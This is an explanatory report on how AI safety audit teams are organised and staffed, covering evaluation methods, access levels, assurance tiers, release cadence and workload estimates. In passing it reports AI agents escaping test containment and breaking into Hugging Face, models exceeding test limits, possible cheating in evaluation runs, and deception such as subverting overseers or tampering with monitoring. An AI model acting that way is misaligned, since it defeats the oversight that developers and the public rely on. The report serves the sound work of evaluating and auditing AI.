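# How AI safety audit teams are organised and staffed, and what that does to the pace of evaluation

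## What AI safety audit teams do and who employs them

An AI safety audit team tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, or checks whether the companies that build those systems follow their own safety rules. Some teams work inside developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while others belong to non-profit organisations, commercial firms and governments. They examine, for example, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether it lies or does things nobody asked it to do. Developers use the findings when deciding whether to release a model and which safeguards to add beforehand.

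NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from autumn 2026, gives an estimate of a few dozen organisations in the field worldwide and reports that no law requires developers to bring in outside evaluators. Outside teams therefore do most of their work under agreements with the companies they examine.

### The working vocabulary

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and an interpretation of the result. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the first year of testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes one common format. Testers give a model software tools and ask it to find a "flag" hidden in a computer system. A program can score the attempt, because the model either produces the flag or does not. Interpreting the score takes more care, because the institute found that performance can vary greatly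 between areas of hacking. A poor score in one area does not show that the model would be useless to an attacker in another.

An audit checks a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, which may be a law, an industry norm or the company's own policy. It can include evaluations, but much of the evidence comes from documents and interviews. In May 2026 the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with the automation of AI research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had drawn on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and question granularity. A team that only tested the model would not have found these faults, because they were in the report's argument.

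The meaning of "evaluation" varies in the literature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the most capable AI systems and their makers. It uses "evaluation" to mean any measurement of a system or of the organisation behind it.

Red-teaming is testing in which people play the attacker. Experts at the AI Security Institute may take a defined scenario, such as a particular crime, and see whether the model helps with each step. They may instead start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explore how far the model can get towards it.

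Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A March 2024 TIME profile of METR described how the group's researchers tested whether a model could copy itself across the internet. They searched for the prompts that produced the best performance, gave the model useful tools, and trained it further on component tasks such as looking through large numbers of files. If a model still fails with this help, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than a failure after one poor prompt. Some teams also switch safeguards off, since a refusal doesn't show what the model knows; OpenAI (2026) describes lowered safeguards as a deliberate feature of some hacking evaluations. Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is if the model has practised on the test tasks, so the AI Security Institute keeps practice tasks separate from test tasks.

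A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A developer that wants to use a new model for its own internal work might claim that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its overseers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that the model has not attempted subversion in internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, the non-profit Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to assess those four claims at OpenAI. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the argument fails if the auditor can refute a claim that the others depend on.

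A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests and their results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it includes outside testers' findings in its system cards where possible, and cited the card for its o3 model as an example. NPR found that system cards can give little detail on how testers reached their results.

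How much an evaluator can learn depends on its level of access to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads the outputs, much as a customer would. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and the activity inside the network as it runs. A researcher with that access could look for internal signs that the model recognises it is being tested. METR (2026) had grey-box access for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Through a remote interface, it received the finished model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. Brundage and colleagues class access to documents, training data and source code separately, as "outside-the-box" access. An audit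 of company practices depends on these materials more than on anything inside the model.

### Who employs the teams, and what they can compel

Developers' own teams have the closest view of the models. OpenAI's Preparedness team develops safety tests for the company's models. Google DeepMind executives told Albergotti (*Inside Google DeepMind’s effort to understand its own creations*, 2024) that they expected to combine human testers with "auto evaluations", in which AI models analyse other models. An internal team can demand records and colleagues' time only as far as management backs it, and it can stop a release only if the company has given it that power. Brundage and colleagues warn of pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots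 as one reason for inviting outsiders.

The best-known outside teams are non-profits. METR concentrates on models that act autonomously and on reviews of companies' risk reports. Apollo Research studies whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions. Transluce is a research organisation whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. None of them can compel a developer to act, but they can turn work down and publish criticism within the terms they have signed. For example, METR did its work on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no compensation for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive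 to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

Commercial firms sell the same kinds of service. Vals AI builds benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for particular industries. EquiStamp does evaluation work under contract. The consultancy Accenture works at Anthropic through Faculty, its specialist AI business. A firm can insist only on what its contract promises, and a client who dislikes the findings can hire another firm next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor might ask "Is my business going to dry up?" after an unfavourable report.

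Most public bodies have less legal authority than they appear to have. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release by agreement with the developers, and neither can force a company to hand over a model. They contribute knowledge of national security threats that private evaluators lack. They may also pass work to private firms. CAISI's predecessor chose the data company Scale AI as an outside evaluator, and Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* presents the arrangement as a way to spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities.

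The EU AI Office has stronger legal backing. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission, which includes the Office, to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models itself and impose fines. But the Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators; NPR describes hiring them as a recommendation.

### From one researcher to a public demand

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. She started ARC Evals alone at the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, and the project became the independent organisation METR in December 2023. The British government had started building its own team the month before. By then companies and governments were already writing plans that relied on safety tests, which made the people who built the tests uneasy. "The evals are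 not ready," METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME in March 2024.

Outside testing had become routine for some developers by the middle of 2025. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the firm Pattern Labs. It also said that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates.

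Audit teams then began to review the arguments companies make about their models, as well as the models themselves. To review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) obtained unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

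The models were also changing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot and only asked it questions. Newer systems use tools and carry out long tasks on their own, so testing them requires a realistic environment that keeps working throughout the test.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and software. OpenAI asked METR to help find out what had happened. In August, OpenAI disclosed incidents at two of its outside testing partners in which models had acted beyond the intended limits of a test. Outside evaluators were suddenly in demand, though their own test set-ups had also proved to be a source of risk.

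In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place outside evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included work with an independent auditor or evaluator. California's governor signed two laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that METR staff received company laptops and office space at Anthropic in October. In November, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four outside organisations. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described evaluators as "a new class of professionals".

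Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the established safety groups were too close to the leading companies. The usual reply is that the field is small and that nearly all people with the right skills have worked with one another at some point. Both can be true, and together they leave a new team with fewer people to recruit.

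### Pace, coverage and depth

People who call safety checks "too slow" or "too thin" may be describing different shortcomings. Pace is the calendar time from the start of a check to a usable conclusion. Coverage is the share of relevant systems, risks and company practices that the team checks. Depth is the effort and evidence behind each conclusion. A team can improve one of these while making another worse, often without noticing.

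In its first year, the AI Security Institute piloted different tiers of testing. The light tier ran automated tests across many areas. These took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, but their accuracy was low and they gave little confidence that the results reflected the best the model could do. The most intensive tier used full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of whether people perform a task better with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search. It took several weeks and covered far fewer areas.

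A team with three weeks before a release can run light tests on hacking, biology and persuasion and finish early, but the institute itself would not base strong claims on those results alone. The team could instead put all its experts on biology for the full three weeks and learn a good deal about it, but nothing about hacking or persuasion.

The institute dealt with this by starting the deeper work only when the light tier produced a worrying result. This saves time, but if the light test misses a danger, the team never starts the examination that might have found it. The institute listed the reliability of that first step among its open questions.

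More staff would help an audit team only if a shortage of staff is what limits it. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four working days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, NPR reports. A larger team might have covered more in that time but would still have had only four days. Teams may also be limited by money, since there is no settled way of paying for independent evaluation, or by the science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR how difficult it is to draw conclusions from results beyond the specific settings of a test. Extra staff could finish an uninformative test sooner, but they would not make it more informative.

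Brundage and colleagues suggest that time and resource constraints "may be the most significant barrier to rigorous assessment". Their judgement is informed, but it rests partly on their own experience, and several of them work for evaluators. It also groups short testing periods, computing budgets, tools and personnel together, so it doesn't show how far organisation and staffing limit safety checks, as distinct from access, money or immature science. This distinction matters to anyone setting up a team, because hiring more people would do little to fix a bad contract.

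## Deciding what to check, how deeply and how often

A team needs to know how much work its mandate requires before it can say whether it has too few people. The mandate may be only a sentence, such as "assess the company's most capable models for serious risks". To estimate the work involved, the team decides what to check, how much evidence each conclusion needs and how often each conclusion needs renewing. For each kind of job, it then multiplies the number of jobs per year by the person-weeks (weeks of work by one person) each job takes, and adds the results to get its yearly workload.

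### The objects of a check

Released models are only part of what a developer runs. Brundage and colleagues describe portfolios that also include snapshots saved during training, previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers, research models that only staff use, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An internal model can do harm without being released, for example if someone steals it or it damages the company's own systems.

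Safeguards need checks of their own, because the same model can reach different users with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 went only to participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. One test of the underlying model's capabilities may cover both, but the team still has to check whether Fable's safeguards hold under attack and whether Anthropic controls who gets Mythos.

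Security covers protecting model weights, training systems and research. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies. Decision-making covers who can approve or stop a release, what records they keep, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff feel free to raise problems. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at computing hardware and how the company uses it. If a company can't account for a large block of computing time, it may have trained a model that the auditors don't know about.

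A team can examine each of these objects for several kinds of risk. Brundage and colleagues propose four: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They compared the list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms, and found that it covered every case that involved both a frontier AI system and very significant harm. This supports the list reasonably well, although past incidents cannot show which future dangers are missing. The list also leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

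An audit can check five objects (released models, internal models, safeguards, security and decision-making) for four kinds of risk, which makes twenty combinations. Some overlap and a few matter little, but listing them makes it easier to see what has been left out. A team that tests released models for misuse and unintended behaviour, which is roughly what most outside evaluators do now, covers two of the twenty.

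### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure the strength of the evidence behind a conclusion, so auditors could conclude at a high AAL that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its chain of thought and the option to switch off safety filters; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
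| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; records of decisions; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of good results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
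| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process; extensive continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

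At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats some of the company's own evaluations, checks records to see whether staff followed the release procedure, and confirms that the model it tested is the one customers receive. At AAL-3 the auditor can also review major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 adds enough checks on hardware and records to satisfy a party that expects cheating, such as a government verifying another country's compliance with an agreement on AI.

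Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. A team planning its work now is therefore, in practice, choosing between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

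The costs are loose estimates, given "with very high uncertainty". They are good enough to show that moving up a level can raise costs from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions, but too imprecise for budgeting. Automation may lower costs, but auditors may also spend more on computing power as the consequences of missing a problem grow, which could cancel the saving.

### How sound tests can give a false picture

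A team can do every test properly and still mislead its readers about the company if it treats a part, or a simplified version, as enough to judge the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved system. The auditor may correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled, while a research model with fewer restrictions is running elsewhere in the company. Auditors can avoid this by getting a list of all the company's models before choosing which to test. At AAL-1, they largely have to trust that list.

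Configuration drift happens when developers change the system around a model after the test, such as its filters, instructions, tools or monitoring thresholds, without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps record one such change on 7 July 2026. Until then, Claude could only search and read through its connection to Microsoft 365. With the new tools switched on, it could also send email and edit files. Suppose a team had tested in June whether a malicious email could mislead the model. Its results might still hold, but the possible damage would have grown, because a misled model could now act through the user's account.

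Safety is also non-compositional, meaning that a system built from safe parts can be unsafe. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat and still help with it when software breaks the task into many small steps. A team that tests only the bare model can miss this risk. It can also overstate the danger from a model with worrying abilities, which may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls. To avoid both mistakes, the team has to test the assembled system as people use it, which takes longer than testing its parts.

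A security review can suffer from boundary mismatch, where it leaves out part of the system that needs protection. A company may protect its public service well, with user authentication and monitoring for abuse, but leave its stored model weights exposed. An attacker who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public service's safeguards. A review limited to the customer-facing service would miss this weakness, which matters most.

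Correcting each of these errors requires an additional job, not more hours on the same test. The job may be an inventory, a check of the live configuration, a test of the full system or a review of internal security. If a team leaves these jobs out of its workload, the errors will remain.

### Periodic, event-triggered and continuous checks

Periodic checks happen on fixed dates, so a manager can staff them months ahead. They suit things that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance, safety culture, incident response and security once or twice a year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that an internal team's findings may go out of date between reviews because AI abilities and the companies themselves grow so fast. It describes half-yearly or quarterly checks for selected high-risk areas. These more frequent checks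 suit models and the fastest-changing controls.

Event-triggered checks follow events such as safety incidents, unexpected gains in ability or the crossing of a preset test threshold, which are examples from the internal-audit paper. An anomaly in the monitoring logs could start a check of the surrounding system, and a release without the required sign-off could start a check of the company's decision-making. These checks put effort where something has changed, but the team can't choose their dates and has to hear about the event before it can start.

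Organisations that build on another company's model have the most difficulty finding out when it has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), on fairness audits of such models, argues that evidence expires whenever the provider changes the model. It advises organisations to use a fixed version where the provider offers one and to record which version answered each request. It also advises them to start a new audit when the provider announces that it will withdraw a model or redirect requests to another, or when the model's "fingerprint", a code identifying the provider's set-up, changes. They should also document their own prompts and scoring rules, since a new result may come from a change in the measurement rather than in the model. The same practices would help a safety team that tests a model over the internet and cannot otherwise see the provider's changes.

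Continuous checks can be done by software that monitors a model's behaviour and configuration and raises an alert when they depart from what the auditor approved. They can also be done by people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) favours evaluators who work with the developer throughout the year, following changes in internal use and checking that repairs last. This requires the evaluator to commit staff permanently and the developer to host them and manage the security risks. The paper accepts that periodic reviews may be enough where internal systems change slowly, but expects few such cases. It cites two American regulators that already work this way. The nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and the bank regulator keeps a continuous presence at institutions with assets above $500 billion.

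The three approaches can be combined, since a company's safety culture changes less often than its software. Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to every finding, such as the model version and the safeguard settings, and automatically downgrade the finding when one of them changes. But deciding which changes count is difficult, and they acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold for a new audit. Auditors spend their time on trivial updates if the threshold is too low, and findings that are no longer true stay in use if it is too high.

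### One developer's releases in 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show how often triggers can fire. They list thirteen launch dates for new models between the start of 2026 and 10 November: 5 and 17 February, 7 and 16 April, 28 May, 9 and 30 June, 24 July, 1, 22 and 28 September, 7 October and 9 November. This count treats each joint launch of a Fable and a Mythos model as one. Counting their separate safeguard settings would make sixteen.

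Launches were 23 days apart on average, but unevenly spaced. There were none between 17 February and 7 April, and four in the 36 days from 1 September to 7 October. A team that spent four weeks on each launch, one at a time, would have needed 52 weeks to cover launches that took place over 40 weeks.

The number of models counted depends on which list a team uses. Anthropic's notes for its apps have no entry for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered by invitation only from 7 April. A team that relied on those notes would have missed one of the year's most capable models. Neither list includes models that only Anthropic's staff used.

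Model launches were also a small part of what changed in September, falling on only three of the eleven dates in the platform notes. Many of the other entries concern billing or administration. The 10 September entry introduced a setting that lets Anthropic's server decide whether an AI agent's action should run, fail or wait for human approval. Changes like this could matter a good deal to a check of safeguards, so someone on the audit team has to read the whole log to find them.

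Events other than upgrades can also call for new checks. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after launching them, and began restoring access on 1 July. An audit team would have had to ask whether the reason for the suspension undermined its earlier findings, and whether the restored systems were the same as the ones it had tested.

Based on the cost estimates for AAL-1, thirteen separate audits would cost between $3.9 million and $7.8 million, about what Brundage and colleagues expect for a year of continuous work at the higher levels. The comparison is crude, because a repeat audit can reuse tests and contracts and because the higher levels are not yet practical. Still, for a developer that launches this often, a new audit each time may not be cheaper than continuous work.

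### An illustrative workload

The figures in this example are invented to show the method. A team covers one developer and expects six major releases, twelve minor releases and two reviews of the organisation in a year.

| Kind of job | Jobs a year | Person-weeks per job | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major release | 6 | 24 | 144 |
| Minor release | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| Organisational review | 2 | 12 | 24 |
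| Total | 20 | | 240 |

A major release might occupy six people for four weeks, and a minor one three people for two weeks. Each organisational review might take three people four weeks. The eighteen releases are slightly more than Anthropic's 2026 pace of about fifteen a year, which leaves room to count a few large changes to tools or safeguards as releases. The total is an amount of work rather than a headcount, since people also take leave and have other duties.

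The total depends heavily on which releases the team classes as major, because moving a single release from minor to major adds 18 person-weeks. The team could call a release major if it is more capable than the developer's existing models, but launch announcements are a poor guide to that. On 28 May Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.8 to its customers as "our most capable model", but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, dated the same day, concluded that it did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

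The rule is also partly circular, because somebody has to test a model to learn that it is minor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports tests in several risk areas, although that model did not advance the company's frontier either. An outside team can use the developer's results to do an initial sort, but it should keep some time in reserve for releases that turn out not to be minor.

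The total of 240 person-weeks includes no time for building tests, on the assumption that suitable ones already exist. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) estimated that running evaluations is often perhaps 10% of the total effort and cost. It also reported that a single set of high-quality tests can take a small research team several months of full-time work. These are one organisation's impressions from two years ago, in an essay that argues for more funding for the kind of work it does. Even so, the omission would be serious, because four people working for three months on a new set of tests would add about 52 person-weeks, more than a fifth of the total. One person assigned to continuous monitoring all year would add about the same amount.

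### What the team loses by cutting

Suppose the team can't find 240 person-weeks and decides to drop the minor releases. It saves 72 person-weeks, or 30% of the work, but leaves twelve of its twenty jobs undone. Some of those releases would have been uneventful, but others might resemble Sonnet 5, which Anthropic judged to pose a very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions), though a higher one than earlier Sonnet models.

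Small changes can also add up. Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 in sixteen weeks, with another version in between. If a team compares each version only with the one before, every change may look minor even as the total change since the last full test grows. The team can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one that was fully tested, which takes little effort.

Suppose that two of the six major releases are internal, meaning that only the developer's own staff use the models. Not checking these two would save 48 person-weeks, but it would also create portfolio blindness, because the team would learn about new abilities only when the developer prepared to sell the models. By then, staff might have been using them for months. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 began during a test at OpenAI, and a team that checked only products on sale would have had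 no reason to examine that test.

Both cuts together halve the workload to 120 person-weeks, leaving four checks of major public releases and two organisational reviews, six of the original twenty jobs. The team could instead cut each minor check from six person-weeks to two. That saves 48 person-weeks, as much as dropping the internal models, and every release still gets a brief examination. The brief checks would miss more, as the AI Security Institute found with its light tier of testing, but the team might still notice that a supposedly minor release needed a full check.

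Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state which risks and types of information the auditor left out and why, for example because resources ran short or the company refused access.

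## Choosing between a compliance function and a research group

Either a compliance function or a research group could take on a workload of 240 person-weeks a year. A compliance function applies fixed procedures on a fixed schedule and records whether the developer met each requirement. A research group designs new tests and decides what to investigate. Many teams do some of both, but their managers still have to decide who may change a test and who can declare the work finished.

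### A compliance function's year

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* sets out a yearly cycle based on the professional standards for internal auditors, who check a company's controls on behalf of its board. They choose what to audit based on risk, so they have more freedom than a team that checks a list of legal requirements. Once the board has approved their plan, though, they follow it much as a compliance function would.

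The auditors start with a register that rates each risk by likelihood and impact. They take a highly rated risk, such as outsiders using a model for a catastrophic cyberattack, and trace the steps that would lead to harm. Then they identify the controls that could prevent it, each of which becomes a candidate for review. In the cyberattack example, the developer's tests should reveal the model's hacking ability before release, filters should block dangerous answers, monitoring should catch misuse that gets past the filters, and an incident team should contain it.

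The head of the team, the Chief Audit Executive, picks the year's reviews from these candidates, and the board or one of its committees approves the list. The paper's example plan allows 100 days for reviewing the developer's hacking tests, 100 for its filters and 80 for incident response. If these are days of one person's work, the three reviews take 56 person-weeks in total, and each takes longer than the 12 person-weeks the previous section's workload example allowed for an organisational review. The executive and the board's audit committee can revisit the plan every quarter, or every month if conditions change quickly.

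The auditors ask whether a control is well designed and whether it works in practice. They finish when they have enough evidence for "reasonable assurance". If the company has restricted their access, they can give only "limited assurance" and have to explain why. The report goes to managers and the board, and each finding has a risk rating, a recommendation, a response from management and a named owner. In one invented finding, the company deleted conversation records under its normal rules before investigators could use them. The auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days, and will close the finding only when they have evidence of the change.

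### How a research group works

METR's best-known test measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it is predicted to complete 50% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR runs the test. METR's staff choose the models themselves. They give priority to evaluations that inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI, but they also test models to answer research questions or "just out of curiosity". They don't promise to test every model, and in early September 2026 Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were among the recent models without a result.

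METR's testers can change much of an evaluation while they run it. They first try the model on a small practice set, choose the software that gives it tools, and adjust the set-up if the model fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. They then run six attempts at each task in a larger test set. Several people review any run in which the model may have cheated, and they can change the score. This typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR has no deadline for publication and waits until the model is public and its own staff have an estimate "that we can stand behind".

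These results go straight to the public. The group also does work for particular readers. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists capabilities, monitoring and risk assessment as the group's three main lines of work, all intended to help companies manage risk and governments track it.

### The case for each form

Fixed procedures make results comparable. When METR revised its time-horizon tasks in January 2026, it added 73, removed 15 and updated 53. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considered the new suite better overall, and most of the new estimates fell within the old ranges of uncertainty. But anyone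 who compared a December score with a February one without knowing about the revision could have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the models.

A compliance function also gives the developer predictable dates, so that engineers and model access can be ready. It keeps records of who accepted each finding and whether anyone fixed it. Independence from the product team, which advocates usually cite as another benefit, comes from reporting to the board, and a research group could do the same.

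The main objection to a compliance function is that it can complete every procedure on time and still miss the danger. The internal-audit paper gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. In 2017 it had risk registers and incident policies on paper but had not fixed known flaws in its software, which attackers then exploited. Auditors who checked practice as well as documents might have found the unrepaired flaws, so Equifax is mainly a warning against shallow compliance.

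The harder problem for AI is that nobody has settled what the fixed procedures should be. In 2024, after its first year, the AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. Apollo Research said the same year that the field had no principled way to measure how hard testers had tried to bring out a model's abilities, which is known as elicitation. A checklist can include elicitation, but ticking it off means little if nobody can say how much is enough.

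A research group can change what it tests when its existing tests stop being informative. In November 2026 METR added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A team that ran only the older tasks, mostly in programming, would have seen continued rapid progress and missed these weaknesses.

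Research groups can also follow up on surprises. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in early November that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as in an earlier period, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected much acceleration. A compliance function would have had to reopen its annual plan to assign four people to one question for that long.

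The objection to research groups is that their coverage depends on what interests them and what companies let them see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the November study, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. The redactions frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. An outside compliance team without legal powers would face the same problem, but it is worse for a research group because readers have no familiar procedure to rely on when the evidence for a new kind of finding is missing.

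Neither a compliance function nor a research group suits every check. A compliance function can review the rules on who can approve a release well, because those rules change slowly and produce documents. Testing a model's abilities suits a research group better, because the abilities change with each version and testing them still involves a lot of research.

### The proposal for internal audit

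In December 2025, researchers at the London organisation Arcadia Impact published *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The paper applies this kind of distinction to a permanent audit team that reports to the developer's board, and divides the team's scope into three levels.

| Level | What auditors ask | How fast findings age | Cost and disruption | What this level misses |
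|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the developer's tests reflect real ability? Do filters hold under attack? | Fast | High | Theft of the model's weights |
| System | Do access controls, monitoring and incident response work in daily use? | At a medium rate | Medium | How often attacks on the model succeed |
| Governance | Did the right people make the decision, with the right information? | Slowly | Low | Whether the technical controls work |

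The developer then has to decide who does the work. An in-house team knows the company's systems and keeps sensitive material inside, but outsiders may not see its audits as independent. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the company has to share more secrets with it, and the firm has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consulting or tools. The paper favours a mixture, in which an in-house head of audit brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. This takes more coordination, since the two groups can duplicate work or leave it unclear who is responsible for a finding.

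The choice need not be permanent. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. This example supports starting with outsiders, although an AI developer would have to give them access to material that would do far more harm than a bank's if it leaked.

The paper treats annual reviews of high-risk areas as the professional baseline, adequate for governance and stable systems. For sudden problems, it suggests quick reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Anthropic launched a model about every 23 days in 2026, and at that rate roughly two more could appear before such a review ended. More frequent reviews also take time from the people under review, who have to give interviews and find documents when they could be working on safety. Software could do some checks continuously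 with less disruption, but somebody would then have to audit the software.

The proposal sorts information into four kinds. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts, and procedural information describes how controls are supposed to work. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what people do in practice. Technical information includes logs, test results and the model's weights. Auditors who see only structural and procedural information can judge how a control is designed but not how well it works. For example, METR used only procedural documents to review OpenAI's method for testing the model gpt-oss-120b, and did not test the model itself.

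For the most sensitive material, the paper proposes "clean rooms", where auditors can read the material on computers cut off from outside networks but cannot copy it. A developer can also limit how long auditors have access and how many queries they make. OpenAI did this when Apollo Research examined the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

The auditors would be separate from both the product teams and the safety teams, and would receive no rewards tied to launches. Someone who moved from a safety team would have to wait before auditing controls they had helped to design. The auditors would therefore audit the developer's evaluation team, among others. The example risk register includes the possibility that a dangerous-capability test misses an important ability. So a developer that creates an internal audit function still needs people to test its models.

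The evidence for the proposal comes mostly from banking and other established industries. It supports the reporting line and the records well, because these work in much the same way in any company. It gives less reason to expect auditors to keep up with the models, and according to the paper, model-level reviews may be infeasible for unreleased models that change quickly.

### Who decides what a result means

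Someone has to interpret a test score before it has any consequences. Apollo Research wrote in November 2024 that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied safeguards and release decisions directly to the abilities that evaluations found. OpenAI's rule at the time allowed it to deploy a model only if it rated the risk "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. OpenAI applied this rule to its own assessment of o1-preview, which it rated medium for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for persuasion. Apollo noted that nobody outside the company had verified the rating.

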